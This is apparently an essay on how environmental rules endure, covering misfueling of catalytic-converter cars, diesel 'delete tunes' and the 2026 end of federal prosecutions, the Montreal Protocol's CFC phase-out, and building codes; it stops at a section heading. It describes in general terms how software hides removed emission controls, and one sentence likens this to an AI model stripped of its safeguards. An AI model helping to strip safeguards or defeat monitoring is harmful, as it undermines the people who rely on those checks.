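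An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 2 percent of fill-ups of converter cars are with leaded petrol. *Vehicle Misfueling in California During 1979* (1980) estimated that about three quarters of the wrongly fuelled vehicles used leaded petrol routinely. If those cars never used anything else, they would make up 1.5 percent of all converter cars, and occasional users would account for the other 0.5 percent of fill-ups. If the occasional users bought leaded petrol for one tank in 25, their cars would make up another 12.5 percent. Then 14 percent of converter cars would have had the wrong fuel at some point, which matches the EPA's figure.

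The match is a little suspect, because an inspector might find nothing unusual in a car that took leaded petrol once in 25 tanks. Other differences must have contributed. Drivers may choose the right fuel more often when someone is watching the pump. The California researchers found that wrong fuelling varied by place and generally rose with a vehicle's age, and the EPA's later survey included cars up to about ten years old. But age can't explain the whole difference, because the Californian rate was also well below the EPA's figures at the time.

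A third method was to ask people to keep records. *Patterns of Vehicle Misfueling in 1981 and 1982* (McNutt, Elliott and Dulla, 1984) analysed fuel diaries from 5,000 families across the United States and concluded that misfueling was widespread. A diary covers many fill-ups of the same car, so it should detect occasional misfueling better than a day of observation at the pump, although some people may not record that they broke the rules.

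### What one tank of leaded petrol did

A single tank of leaded petrol does lasting damage to a car's catalytic converter, so the number of cars that ever took leaded petrol matters more for emissions than the share of fill-ups suggests. In EPA's *Casual misfueling of catalyst equipped vehicles*, testers measured the emissions of five cars, then ran each on one tank of leaded petrol, followed by three tanks of unleaded to see whether the converter recovered. They then repeated the whole sequence.

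| Average emissions, as a percentage of the original level | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| After the first tank of leaded petrol | 344 | 204 |
| After the second recovery | 214 | 125 |

Five cars is a small sample, but an EPA overview of several test programmes gives similar averages, in which one tank of leaded petrol tripled emissions of hydrocarbons and doubled those of carbon monoxide. Slightly poisoned converters regained some activity when the cars returned to unleaded petrol. But continued use of leaded petrol caused a permanent loss, and cars built to the 1980 standards eventually emitted more than the 1975 standards allowed.

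Drivers in the California surveys gave price as a main reason for using leaded petrol. They also mentioned performance, including "pinging", the noise an engine makes when fuel ignites at the wrong moment, and said that unleaded was sometimes unavailable. Most got round the restrictor by altering it or the filler neck. Drivers used the wrong fuel more than twice as often at self-service pumps as at pumps with an attendant. Attendants had good reason to refuse them, since the station could be fined, but drivers who intended to cheat would also have chosen self-service.

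### Why wrong fuelling ended

GAO's *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979), a review by Congress's auditors, concluded that active enforcement against individual drivers who tampered would take a large staff and was probably impractical at the federal level. The auditors thought public awareness was more promising. Regular vehicle inspections could do more, because owners who expect someone to check the fuel filler neck have a reason to leave it alone. But inspections work only where a state or city runs them and checks the parts that owners tamper with.

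By 1986, the EPA allowed less than a tenth as much lead in a gallon of leaded petrol as it had in 1982, so filling a car built for unleaded with leaded petrol added much less lead. The 1996 ban then removed leaded petrol from the pumps, so even drivers who had widened their filler necks could no longer buy it.

Inspections probably reduced wrong fuelling in some places before then, but it is hard to say by how much because leaded petrol was becoming scarcer over the same years. Only the disappearance of leaded petrol could end the practice everywhere, including in places that never inspected cars, and it required nothing of car owners. The limits on refiners protected converters better than the restrictor did.

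Removing lead from petrol did nothing to stop people from taking off catalytic converters or disconnecting other controls. The best recent evidence on this kind of tampering concerns diesel trucks, whose owners often have more to gain from it.

### Half a million diesel pickups

A modern diesel pickup has several emission controls. A recirculation system sends exhaust back through the engine so that less nitrogen oxide forms, a filter traps soot, and a catalyst breaks down some of the remaining nitrogen oxides. An onboard diagnostic system monitors these controls and turns on a warning light when one fails. According to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), owners remove the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, to get more power or better fuel economy, or to customise the truck.

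The usual tool is a software file called a "delete tune". It reprograms the engine to run without the controls and stops the diagnostic system from reporting that they are missing, so the warning light stays off. The owner can then replace the filter and catalysts with a plain pipe.

The EPA estimated from sales records that people had removed the controls from about 557,000 larger diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019, or some 15 percent of those certified with controls. It assumed that each tune sold meant one truck with its controls removed, which is reasonable because sellers usually lock a tune to a single vehicle. Reported sales account directly for about 352,000 of the trucks. For the rest, the agency had figures from only some distributors, so it assumed that these covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of a product's sales and scaled up. It left out 12 product lines for which it had no data,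 and did not claim to know how common tampering was nationally.

These trucks will emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over the rest of their working lives. In tests, trucks with all their controls removed or disabled emitted 30 to 300 times as much as before.

A few stripped trucks can produce much of a fleet's pollution. An intact modern pickup emits about 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, while the EPA measured about 8 to 10 grams per mile from stripped ones. If 100 pickups each drive one mile, and two of them are stripped and emit 8 grams each, those two produce 16 grams and the other 98 produce 19.6. The two stripped trucks then emit 45 percent of the nitrogen oxides, and the total is 78 percent higher than if every truck were intact.

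More generally, if a share *p* of the trucks is stripped and each of these emits *r* times as much as an intact one, the stripped trucks' share of emissions is

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

If a stripped truck emits 40 times as much as an intact one, stripped trucks account for half of all emissions once they make up 1 in 41 trucks, or about 2.4 percent. The real ratio is lower on average, because many older trucks had weaker controls to begin with and some had already driven for years before they were stripped. Based on the EPA's lifetime estimates, a stripped truck emits about as much as 17 intact ones. Even at that ratio, stripped trucks would cause about a quarter of the pollution if they made up 2 percent of all trucks, and three quarters if they made up 15 percent.

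### The end of criminal prosecutions

On 21 January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over "defeat devices" (parts and software that disable emission controls) and to bring no new ones. The order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. Tampering remains illegal, and the Justice Department said it would still seek civil penalties "when appropriate".

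The legal dispute is over which part of the Clean Air Act applies. The part on vehicles prohibits tampering but provides only civil penalties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025). Prosecutors had therefore relied on another part, which makes it a crime to tamper with monitoring devices that the Act requires people to maintain, and argued that a truck's onboard diagnostics are such a device. Tracy Coiteux, a repair shop owner appealing her conviction, replied that the Act does not require anyone to maintain them. The department based its new policy on the same argument, and also cited the efficient use of its resources and a wish to avoid "overcriminalization".

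The EPA's career lawyers disagreed in an internal memo that CBS News reviewed. They argued that the law requires people to maintain these systems in "multiple respects", because Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as when new. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer at the department, called the order "essentially a confession of error" in a case the government had won at trial, and doubted that officials had applied the rigorous standards such a confession requires.

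Coiteux's argument is plausible, since the government itself maintained for decades that altering a vehicle's emission system was not a crime. But by November 2024 two federal district courts had allowed criminal charges, according to Inside EPA's *Second Court Holds Air Act Allows Criminal Vehicle Tampering Charges* (2024). The department changed its policy before the appeals court ruled.

Most enforcement had been civil. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) reports that from fiscal year 2020 to 2023, the EPA completed 172 civil cases with penalties of $55.5 million, and 17 criminal cases that led to $5.6 million in penalties and a total of 54 months of prison time. Ending criminal prosecution therefore removes fairly few cases, but it also removes the threat of prison, and fines alone may be a weak deterrent. For example, Aaron Rudolf and his company faced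 $10 million in civil and criminal penalties for selling or installing more than 250,000 devices, according to Guillén's *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (2026). That is less than $40 per device, when the law allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for each. President Trump pardoned Rudolf and eight other people in July 2026.

A later administration could resume prosecutions, because the rule has not changed. SEMA (2026), the trade association for makers of specialty car parts, welcomed the decision but warned its members that it reflected only the current administration's discretion. Restoring the controls already removed from trucks would take longer. About half the stripped trucks in the EPA's data had their controls removed by the age of three, so many will run without them for a decade or more unless someone reinstalls the equipment.

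### What predicts removal

Owners seem more likely to remove emission controls when they gain a lot by it, when removal takes little money and skill, when others can't easily detect it, and when someone sells it as a service.

| | Leaded petrol in a converter car | Stripping a diesel pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's gain | Cheaper fuel and less pinging | More power, better mileage, fewer repairs |
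| Cost and skill | Widening the filler neck once | Buying software and often replacing exhaust parts |
| Detection | An attendant or inspector can see the altered neck | The software keeps the warning light off |
| Market in removal | Hardly needed | At least 32 makers of delete tunes, plus dealers and workshops |

These two cases suggest that a market can cancel out the protection that comes from technical difficulty, though they can't show how much each factor matters separately. Few truck owners could rewrite engine software, but once one person has done so, others can buy copies, as with an AI model stripped of its safeguards. One business that removed the controls' software remotely charged up to $4,500 per truck and brought in $4.3 million in two years, as Reichley reported in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (2026).

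Because defeat devices are sold in a market, enforcers can also pursue the manufacturers and suppliers, who are far fewer than truck owners. Federal officials have concentrated on these businesses. The January 2026 decision therefore most benefits the people enforcers could most practically reach.

### Making a truck depend on its controls

Another approach is to make the vehicle work badly without its controls. Many diesel trucks need exhaust fluid for the catalyst that breaks down nitrogen oxides, and EPA rules required the engine to lose power if the fluid ran out or the system detected a fault. Drivers therefore had to keep buying fluid to keep their trucks usable for work.

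The power cuts also affected drivers who had done nothing wrong. In very cold weather the system can register a fault while the engine is running normally, and one truck shut down in a blizzard on a remote Alaskan highway, according to Alaska Native News' *EPW Committee Advances Sullivan's Cold Weather Diesel Reliability Act*. Failures like this give owners another reason to remove the controls, and they have helped turn owners' complaints into a political issue. A Senate committee has approved a bill to prevent cold-weather shutdowns and exempt vehicles that operate mainly in cold climates from the fluid requirements.

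In July 2026 the EPA proposed ending the power cuts while keeping the numerical limit on emissions. Environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They estimated that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without exhaust fluid, nitrogen oxide emissions from all heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could rise by up to 38 percent.

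Truck stops and other fuel retailers also want to keep the power cuts as a backstop, according to The Trucker's *Fuel retailers urge EPA to safeguard emissions reductions achievements*. They have invested in selling the fluid at more than 100,000 places in North America, and they fear that drivers will stop buying it if they think it is optional. Like the refiners that had paid for octane equipment, they now have money at stake in a rule that limits other people's pollution.

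## How substitutes, trade rules and payments sustained the phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs, and more than $128 billion worth of installed equipment relied on them, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). By 1994 the European Union had cut its consumption of CFCs and related chemicals by 88 percent, although industries had insisted that they had no acceptable alternative.

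CFCs are harmful because they are so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light splits the CFCs there and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in a second reaction and can repeat the process, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring.

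In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to cut five CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998 and to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten more years to comply. The limits applied to both production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead. Governments could choose their own methods, such as taxes, quotas or bans.

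The American government could enforce its lead rules by fining refiners. A treaty does not bind a country that refuses to sign it, so the CFC phase-out had to give countries other reasons to join and stay.

### Producers that could sell the replacement

CFC makers at first paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who took part in the phase-out. But in October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer, announced that, with appropriate incentives, it could sell substitutes in volume within five years.

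The incentives mattered because the substitutes cost more. In 1987 an expert team assembled by the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram. Few customers would pay that while CFCs were on sale, so a company that developed a substitute needed a rule to create a market for it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty gave them new markets to replace the ones it closed.

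The chemical industry resisted controls on CFCs for more than a decade, and the British producer ICI was still sceptical of the science after governments had signed the Protocol. That history is hard to reconcile with the claim, made by some opponents of the treaty, that chemical companies invented the ozone problem to replace products whose patents were expiring. DuPont's commercial interest explains why it stopped resisting better than it explains why governments acted.

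Producers' profits from substitutes explain only part of why the phase-out lasted, because producers lost much of the market they had expected to keep. In 1989 DuPont forecast that by 2000 two families of substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), would replace 39 percent of CFC use. Four years later it expected only 26 percent, while its forecast for methods that needed no fluorocarbons had risen from 32 to 49 percent. Governments brought the deadlines forward even as the producers' share shrank, which suggests that profits were not the main support for the phase-out.

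Many users found they were better off without CFCs. Texas Instruments changed how it made circuit boards so that the boards needed less cleaning, which saved over $300,000 a year. Hydrocarbon propellants in aerosol cans saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. These users had no reason to return to CFCs, whatever happened to the treaty.

Companies needed outside pressure to give up CFCs, even when substitutes were cheap. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Andersen and colleagues describe how European companies sold CFC-free aerosols there while claiming at home that no alternatives existed. Most of these companies went on using CFCs in Europe. Pressure other than regulation could also work, since nearly all American aerosol makers had switched before the ban in response to boycotts and to competitors that advertised their products as ozone-safe.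 Once companies had switched, the low cost of substitutes gave them a reason not to go back.

### Equipment designed for one refrigerant

A refrigerator works properly only with a refrigerant that suits its compressor, seals and lubricant. This at first protected CFCs, since every refrigerator in use needed them, but it began to protect the substitutes once manufacturers had redesigned their products. For example, the HFC that replaced CFCs in car air conditioners does not mix well with the mineral oil in older systems, so carmakers had to change the lubricant and some parts as well as the gas.

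The refrigerant was a small part of the cost of replacing CFCs. If a refrigerator holds a quarter of a kilogram, the substitute would add between $0.65 and $1.75 at the prices the EPA's experts estimated. The expensive step was redesigning the product and the factory. A manufacturer that had done this and wanted to return to CFCs would have had to redesign both again to save about a dollar per refrigerator.

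Written specifications could also keep CFCs in use. Military contracts had required suppliers to use ozone-depleting chemicals, so a supplier could not switch on its own. Armed forces came to see ozone depletion as a security risk, dropped these specifications and helped develop alternatives, which they made available worldwide.

### Why joining paid once enough others had joined

Every country benefits from a thicker ozone layer, including those that do nothing to protect it, so a government may prefer to let others bear the cost. Restricting CFCs in only some countries can also cause leakage, in which production moves to countries without restrictions and cancels part of the benefit.

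The Protocol dealt with both problems by restricting trade with countries outside it. From January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-members, and from January 1993 they had to ban exports to them too. The import ban was later extended to listed products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the controls. Export controls on AI chips, by contrast, are meant to keep certain countries from getting the chips at all.

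*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) explains how a ban on trade between members and non-members of an agreement can change each country's decision. In an invented example, ten identical countries each decide whether to join by phasing out CFCs. Doing so costs a country 5 units and gives each of the ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. Each country also gains 1 unit from trading with each other country, unless a ban prevents that trade. The table shows what one country gets.

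| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

Without the ban, a country always does 4 units better by staying out, so nobody joins and each country gets 9, even though each would get 14 if all joined. With the ban, each time another country joins, a country that stays out gains 1 unit of ozone protection but loses 1 unit of trade, so its total stays at 9, while the value of joining rises by 2. If *k* others have joined, joining is worth 2*k* − 4, which is more than 9 once *k* reaches 7. Because of this tipping point, countries prefer to join only if at least 7 others have, so the treaty can end up with either no members or all of them.

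Negotiators can avoid the bad outcome by having the treaty take effect only once enough countries have ratified it. In the example, they would require eight ratifications, since each country would then have seven partners and no reason to leave. The Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986.

South Korea's decision to join the Montreal Protocol in 1992 fits the argument that trade rules encouraged membership. Its CFC production rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, much of it to America and Europe, and factories cleaned circuit boards with CFCs. The Protocol required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs as well as goods containing them. In 1993 members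 decided against the wider ban because inspectors could not detect CFCs in a finished circuit board and the cost of trying would have far outweighed the benefit.

South Korea had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol besides the trade rules, including the ten-year delay for developing countries, technical help and the prospect of funding. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of these incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner (2015) as more systematic evidence that, because of the trade rules, early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.

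Barrett also says that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. The bans were legally in force from 1990, so he must mean that they cut off little trade. Countries believed the threat because carrying it out would benefit members by preventing leakage. The trade bans resembled a minimum wall thickness in a building more than a fine, in that they worked without anyone having to catch an offender.

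The way the Protocol counts exports gave exporting countries a further reason to persuade their customers to join. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30 would normally be counted as consuming 90. From 1993, however, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If all of this country's customers were outside the treaty, its official consumption would be 120 tonnes, which could put it over its limit.

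Trade restrictions are not reliable for every problem. If a measure costs a lot compared with the value of trade, the tipping point may be out of reach, and countries that expect others to stay out will stay out too. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory, where players voted on whether to link trade to a public good. Players tried to create the link more often when one vote was enough, but they succeeded more often, and did better overall, when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point.

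### Paying for the change in poorer countries

The trade bans were not enough to bring in most developing countries, and very few apart from Mexico joined before 1990. Developing countries had done little to cause ozone depletion and expected to need many more refrigerators. India and China, with nearly 40 percent of the world's population between them, said they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

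At a meeting in London in 1990, members agreed to create what became the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Members set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and another $80 million to cover India and China. The amounts rose to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. According to Barrett, contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing and developed countries have seven seats each on the committee that approves projects. If members can't agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of each group.

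Payments and trade bans support each other. In the example above, if someone else pays 4 of the 5 units that joining costs, joining is worth 2*k* and becomes the better choice once five others have joined instead of seven. The OECD describes roughly this sequence. The Fund brought in India and China, and because the treaty then covered so much of the world market, the trade rules gave almost every other country a reason to join.

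The costs were modest by the standards of aid. In 1997 the World Bank's projects under the Fund came to $250 million and aimed to eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of use, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, at less than $5 per kilogram. The money was slow to arrive, particularly in the early years. But once a factory had converted, the new equipment stayed in place without further payments, whereas a subsidy for each tonne of reduced emissions would have had to continue.

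A badly designed payment can give companies a financial interest in continuing the harm it is meant to reduce. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, companies in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when they make an HCFC refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate by Michael Wara that these credits could earn them almost twice as much as the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant so that they would have more HFC-23 to destroy. Destroying the gas directly would have cost less than €100 million, and buying the same result through credits cost about €4.6 billion more.

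### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol's original limits would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer, so its success depended on members tightening them later. The OECD reports estimates by Dutch and American researchers that skin cancer incidence would have quadrupled by 2100 with no restrictions and doubled under the 1987 terms. Under the terms members had agreed by 1992, the researchers estimated that it would peak around 2060 at about 10 percent above normal.

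Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten limits on CFCs quickly because they did not have to ratify each change. To tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they need only an "adjustment", which binds every member six months after their meeting adopts it. They can adopt an adjustment by majority vote, though in practice they have acted by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Using these procedures, members replaced a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 with a complete phase-out in developed countries by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses.

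Trade rules also helped spread the amendments. A country that had joined the Protocol but not ratified a later amendment counted as a non-member for trade in the chemicals that the amendment covered. Ratification was still slow. In 1997 the Protocol had 163 members, but only 72 had ratified the 1992 amendment.

Jordan and Moore warned that a scheduled review also gives opponents a date on which to weaken a rule. Reviews of the Protocol have mostly tightened it, probably in part because of who advised the members. The Protocol set up expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Andersen and colleagues say that the technology panel included industry and military experts, chiefly from organisations that had pledged to stop using the chemicals. These experts knew which alternatives worked. Members did not always follow the panels' advice. In 1997 they rejected a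 faster phase-out of HCFCs, arguing that HCFCs were still better than CFCs, and they accepted one only in 2007.

It was also important that the Montreal Protocol's limits were permanent. A chemical company deciding whether to build a plant for substitutes could expect the limits to outlast the plant. The Kyoto Protocol's first targets, by contrast, covered five years, after which governments had to negotiate again.

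### Smuggling to keep old equipment running

The phase-out created a black market almost at once. After 1995 producers in developed countries could no longer make CFCs for ordinary domestic use, but people still owned air conditioners and refrigerators that needed them, and black-market CFCs were cheaper than the alternatives. The OECD gives an estimate of 20,000 tonnes traded illegally each year, about half of what the European Union had consumed legally in 1994.

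Exceptions in the treaty made smuggling easier to hide. Developing countries could still make CFCs, developed countries could still export some to them, and the limits did not apply to recycled CFCs. A smuggler could therefore label new CFCs as recycled, or declare that a shipment was only passing through a country and then sell it there. Russia and some other former communist countries also kept producing CFCs after their deadline.

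In 1997 members agreed to require licences for every import and export, so that officials in the exporting and importing countries could compare records. They also barred any country still producing a chemical in breach of its deadline from exporting "used" supplies of it. Members generally offered countries in breach help with the phase-out instead of punishing them, because they feared that a country facing something like a trial would become defensive. Several governments reported their own violations under this procedure.

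CFC smuggling resembled drivers' use of leaded petrol, because both gave people a cheaper way to run equipment they already owned. The drivers were disabling a safeguard, though, while owners of CFC equipment were trying to keep an appliance working as its makers had intended. Their demand disappeared as the appliances wore out.

### How scientists found illegal CFC-11

A more serious violation came after the global ban on CFC production took effect in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

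The researchers inferred the emissions from air samples taken at remote stations. Sunlight destroys a small and fairly steady share of the world's CFC-11 each year, so they could estimate how much people were adding from how fast the total fell. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the air holds 5 million tonnes and loses 2 percent, or 100,000 tonnes, to sunlight each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 60,000. If the fall then slows to 27,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to about 73,000.

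The actual decline slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which suggested a source in the north. Changes in how air moved in the stratosphere could have exaggerated the increase, perhaps by up to a factor of two, but could not explain all of it.

To find the source of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are often downwind of China. They compared peaks in CFC-11 with models of where the air had come from, and found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Most of this increase came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers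 could not locate the rest, partly because many regions have no suitable stations nearby.

Emissions then fell. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level by 2019. Axios' *Earth's ozone layer recovery back on track* (2023) reports that a later UN-backed assessment also found a significant decline since 2018. The timing suggests that publicity led the Chinese authorities to act against the producers, although air measurements cannot show why a factory stopped.

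The Protocol's official reporting system had missed the violation. That system had long depended on governments to count their own production, and by August 1997 only 43 of 161 countries had reported their figures for 1996. Independent measurements detected the violation under unusually favourable conditions, since CFC-11 lasts for decades, spreads through the whole atmosphere and has no natural source, and two stations happened to be in the right place. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. A violation that leaves nothing in the air would be much harder to detect.

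### The CFCs still in old foam and equipment

The illegal CFC-11 will also do harm later, because much of it is probably still inside foam. Scientists call the CFCs held in old foam, refrigerators and fire-fighting systems "banks". The Protocol limits how much of these chemicals countries make and trade, but it does not require anyone to remove them from the walls of a building.

Long-lived equipment can keep a safeguard in place after its repeal, but with CFCs it prolongs the harm after a ban. Many CFC refrigerators keep running for years after production ends, and insulation foam can hold its gas for much longer. Foam that loses 3 percent of its remaining CFCs each year still holds almost half of the original amount after 25 years. A building owner gains nothing by having the gas captured at demolition unless somebody pays for it or the law requires it.

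Trade can move the problem to poorer countries. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were making their countries dependent on CFCs just as the rest of the world abandoned them. Members recommended controls on this trade but did not make them binding.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last a long time in the air and still leak from banks, the stocks held in old equipment and foam. Over Antarctica, the excess of ozone-depleting substances above the level before the ozone hole has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a statement by the UN's weather agency. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies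 continued.

The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single year shows little about the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, with a maximum ozone loss of 36.7 million tons, more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting substances in the air were still as high as in 2000.

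One of the treaty's exemptions is also causing more harm than negotiators expected. The Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material, for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a study published that April, which found that feedstock use had grown by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent was escaping. If that continues, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. This is an example of drift, since the exemption stayed the same while the industry around it grew.

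### A substitute that brought a new harm

HCFCs, the first widely used substitutes in refrigeration, still contain chlorine, but most of it never reaches the stratosphere. A kilogram of an HCFC does at most about 11 percent as much damage to ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11. Governments accepted HCFCs as a temporary measure and added them to the Protocol in 1992. Manufacturers adopted HFCs as a longer-term substitute because they contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

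The phase-out of CFCs still helped the climate, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too. Barrett cites a 2007 study which found that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. But HFCs became hard to remove for the same reasons that CFCs were unlikely to return. Manufacturers had designed equipment around HFCs, technicians had learned to service that equipment, and chemical companies had built plants to produce the HFCs it used.

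Since HFCs do not deplete ozone, members could not deal with them through an adjustment and needed an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The amendment requires countries to phase HFCs down but not to eliminate them. According to WMO, 164 parties had ratified it by September 2025, and it should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Members did not have to negotiate a new system because they could reuse the Protocol's panels, its Fund and its distinction between richer and poorer countries.

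In 2020 the U.S. Congress, with support from makers of air conditioners and refrigerators, passed a law to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. The EPA then limited the HFCs that manufacturers could use in new equipment. In September 2025 it proposed looser limits and later deadlines for some of that equipment, but it cannot repeal the cap on total supply, which is in the law itself.

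A delay of this kind does not help manufacturers that have already redesigned their products, because they would face competitors selling cheaper, older designs. Refiners that had paid for new equipment faced similar competition from small refiners seeking looser lead limits. More new machines would also need HFCs while the legal supply kept shrinking, which would tend to raise the price of servicing existing machines.

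## How building codes become fixed in the building stock

A building code, which sets minimum standards for construction, takes many decades to reach most buildings because buildings last so long. A rule about new refrigerators, by comparison, reaches most kitchens within a couple of decades, which is roughly how long refrigerators last. The long life of buildings also means that the protection a code has already produced can outlast the code.

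### From a model code to an occupied building

American governments usually base their building codes on a model code, which a private organisation publishes and which has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. The most widely used are the I-Codes of the International Code Council. States can depart from the model. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2023-108* (2023), for example, lets the state's two code councils, whose members include builders, engineers and inspectors, use model codes as guidance without adopting them. It requires the councils to hold a public hearing before adopting any part of the code. If a change would add $80 or more to the cost of a home, they must also ask the state budget office to estimate its economic effects.

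Local officials check a builder's plans against the code before issuing a permit. In Florida, the edition in force on the day of the application governs the work for the life of the permit, according to National Law Review's *New Florida Building Code Edition Takes Effect Dec. 31, 2026*. A developer who applies before December 31, 2026 can therefore keep building to the old edition after the new one takes effect.

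Inspectors then visit at stages when they can still see the work. *House Bill 488* (Marsilio, 2023), an analysis for North Carolina's legislators, lists the inspections the state requires: footings, the ground under the slab, foundation, pipes and wires before walls cover them, frame, insulation, fire protection and the finished building.

The last step is permission to occupy. In North Carolina cities and counties that choose to enforce the insulation standards, nobody may live in a home begun since 1978, and no electricity supplier may connect it, until an inspector has certified its insulation. Officials do not have to track down offenders, because a builder can hardly sell a house without power.

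### Why older buildings are usually exempt

New code requirements mostly don't apply to existing buildings until somebody alters them, and sometimes not even then. In North Carolina, the owner of a commercial building that opened before 2012 can renovate or extend it under the 2011 energy rules, as long as any extension leaves the building no larger than one and a half times its original area.

Existing buildings are exempt partly because putting steel into a wall is much cheaper before the wall is finished. PreventionWeb's *Natural hazard mitigation saves* (2019), a summary of research by the National Institute of Building Sciences, reports that adopting model codes saves $11 for every $1 spent, while private owners who strengthen existing buildings save $4. The two figures cover different buildings and different work, so the comparison is rough. The exemption probably also makes codes easier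 to pass, since current owners have little reason to oppose them.

Lawmakers sometimes apply new requirements to existing buildings, usually when the required feature is cheap and easy to add. North Carolina, for example, requires carbon monoxide alarms in existing hotels as well as new ones.

Repealing a building code also doesn't change finished buildings, and owners have little reason to remove the protections themselves. Unlike someone who strips the emissions controls from a diesel truck, a homeowner who removed the steel straps from a roof would pay for the work and get only a weaker house.

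### How fast a code reaches the whole stock

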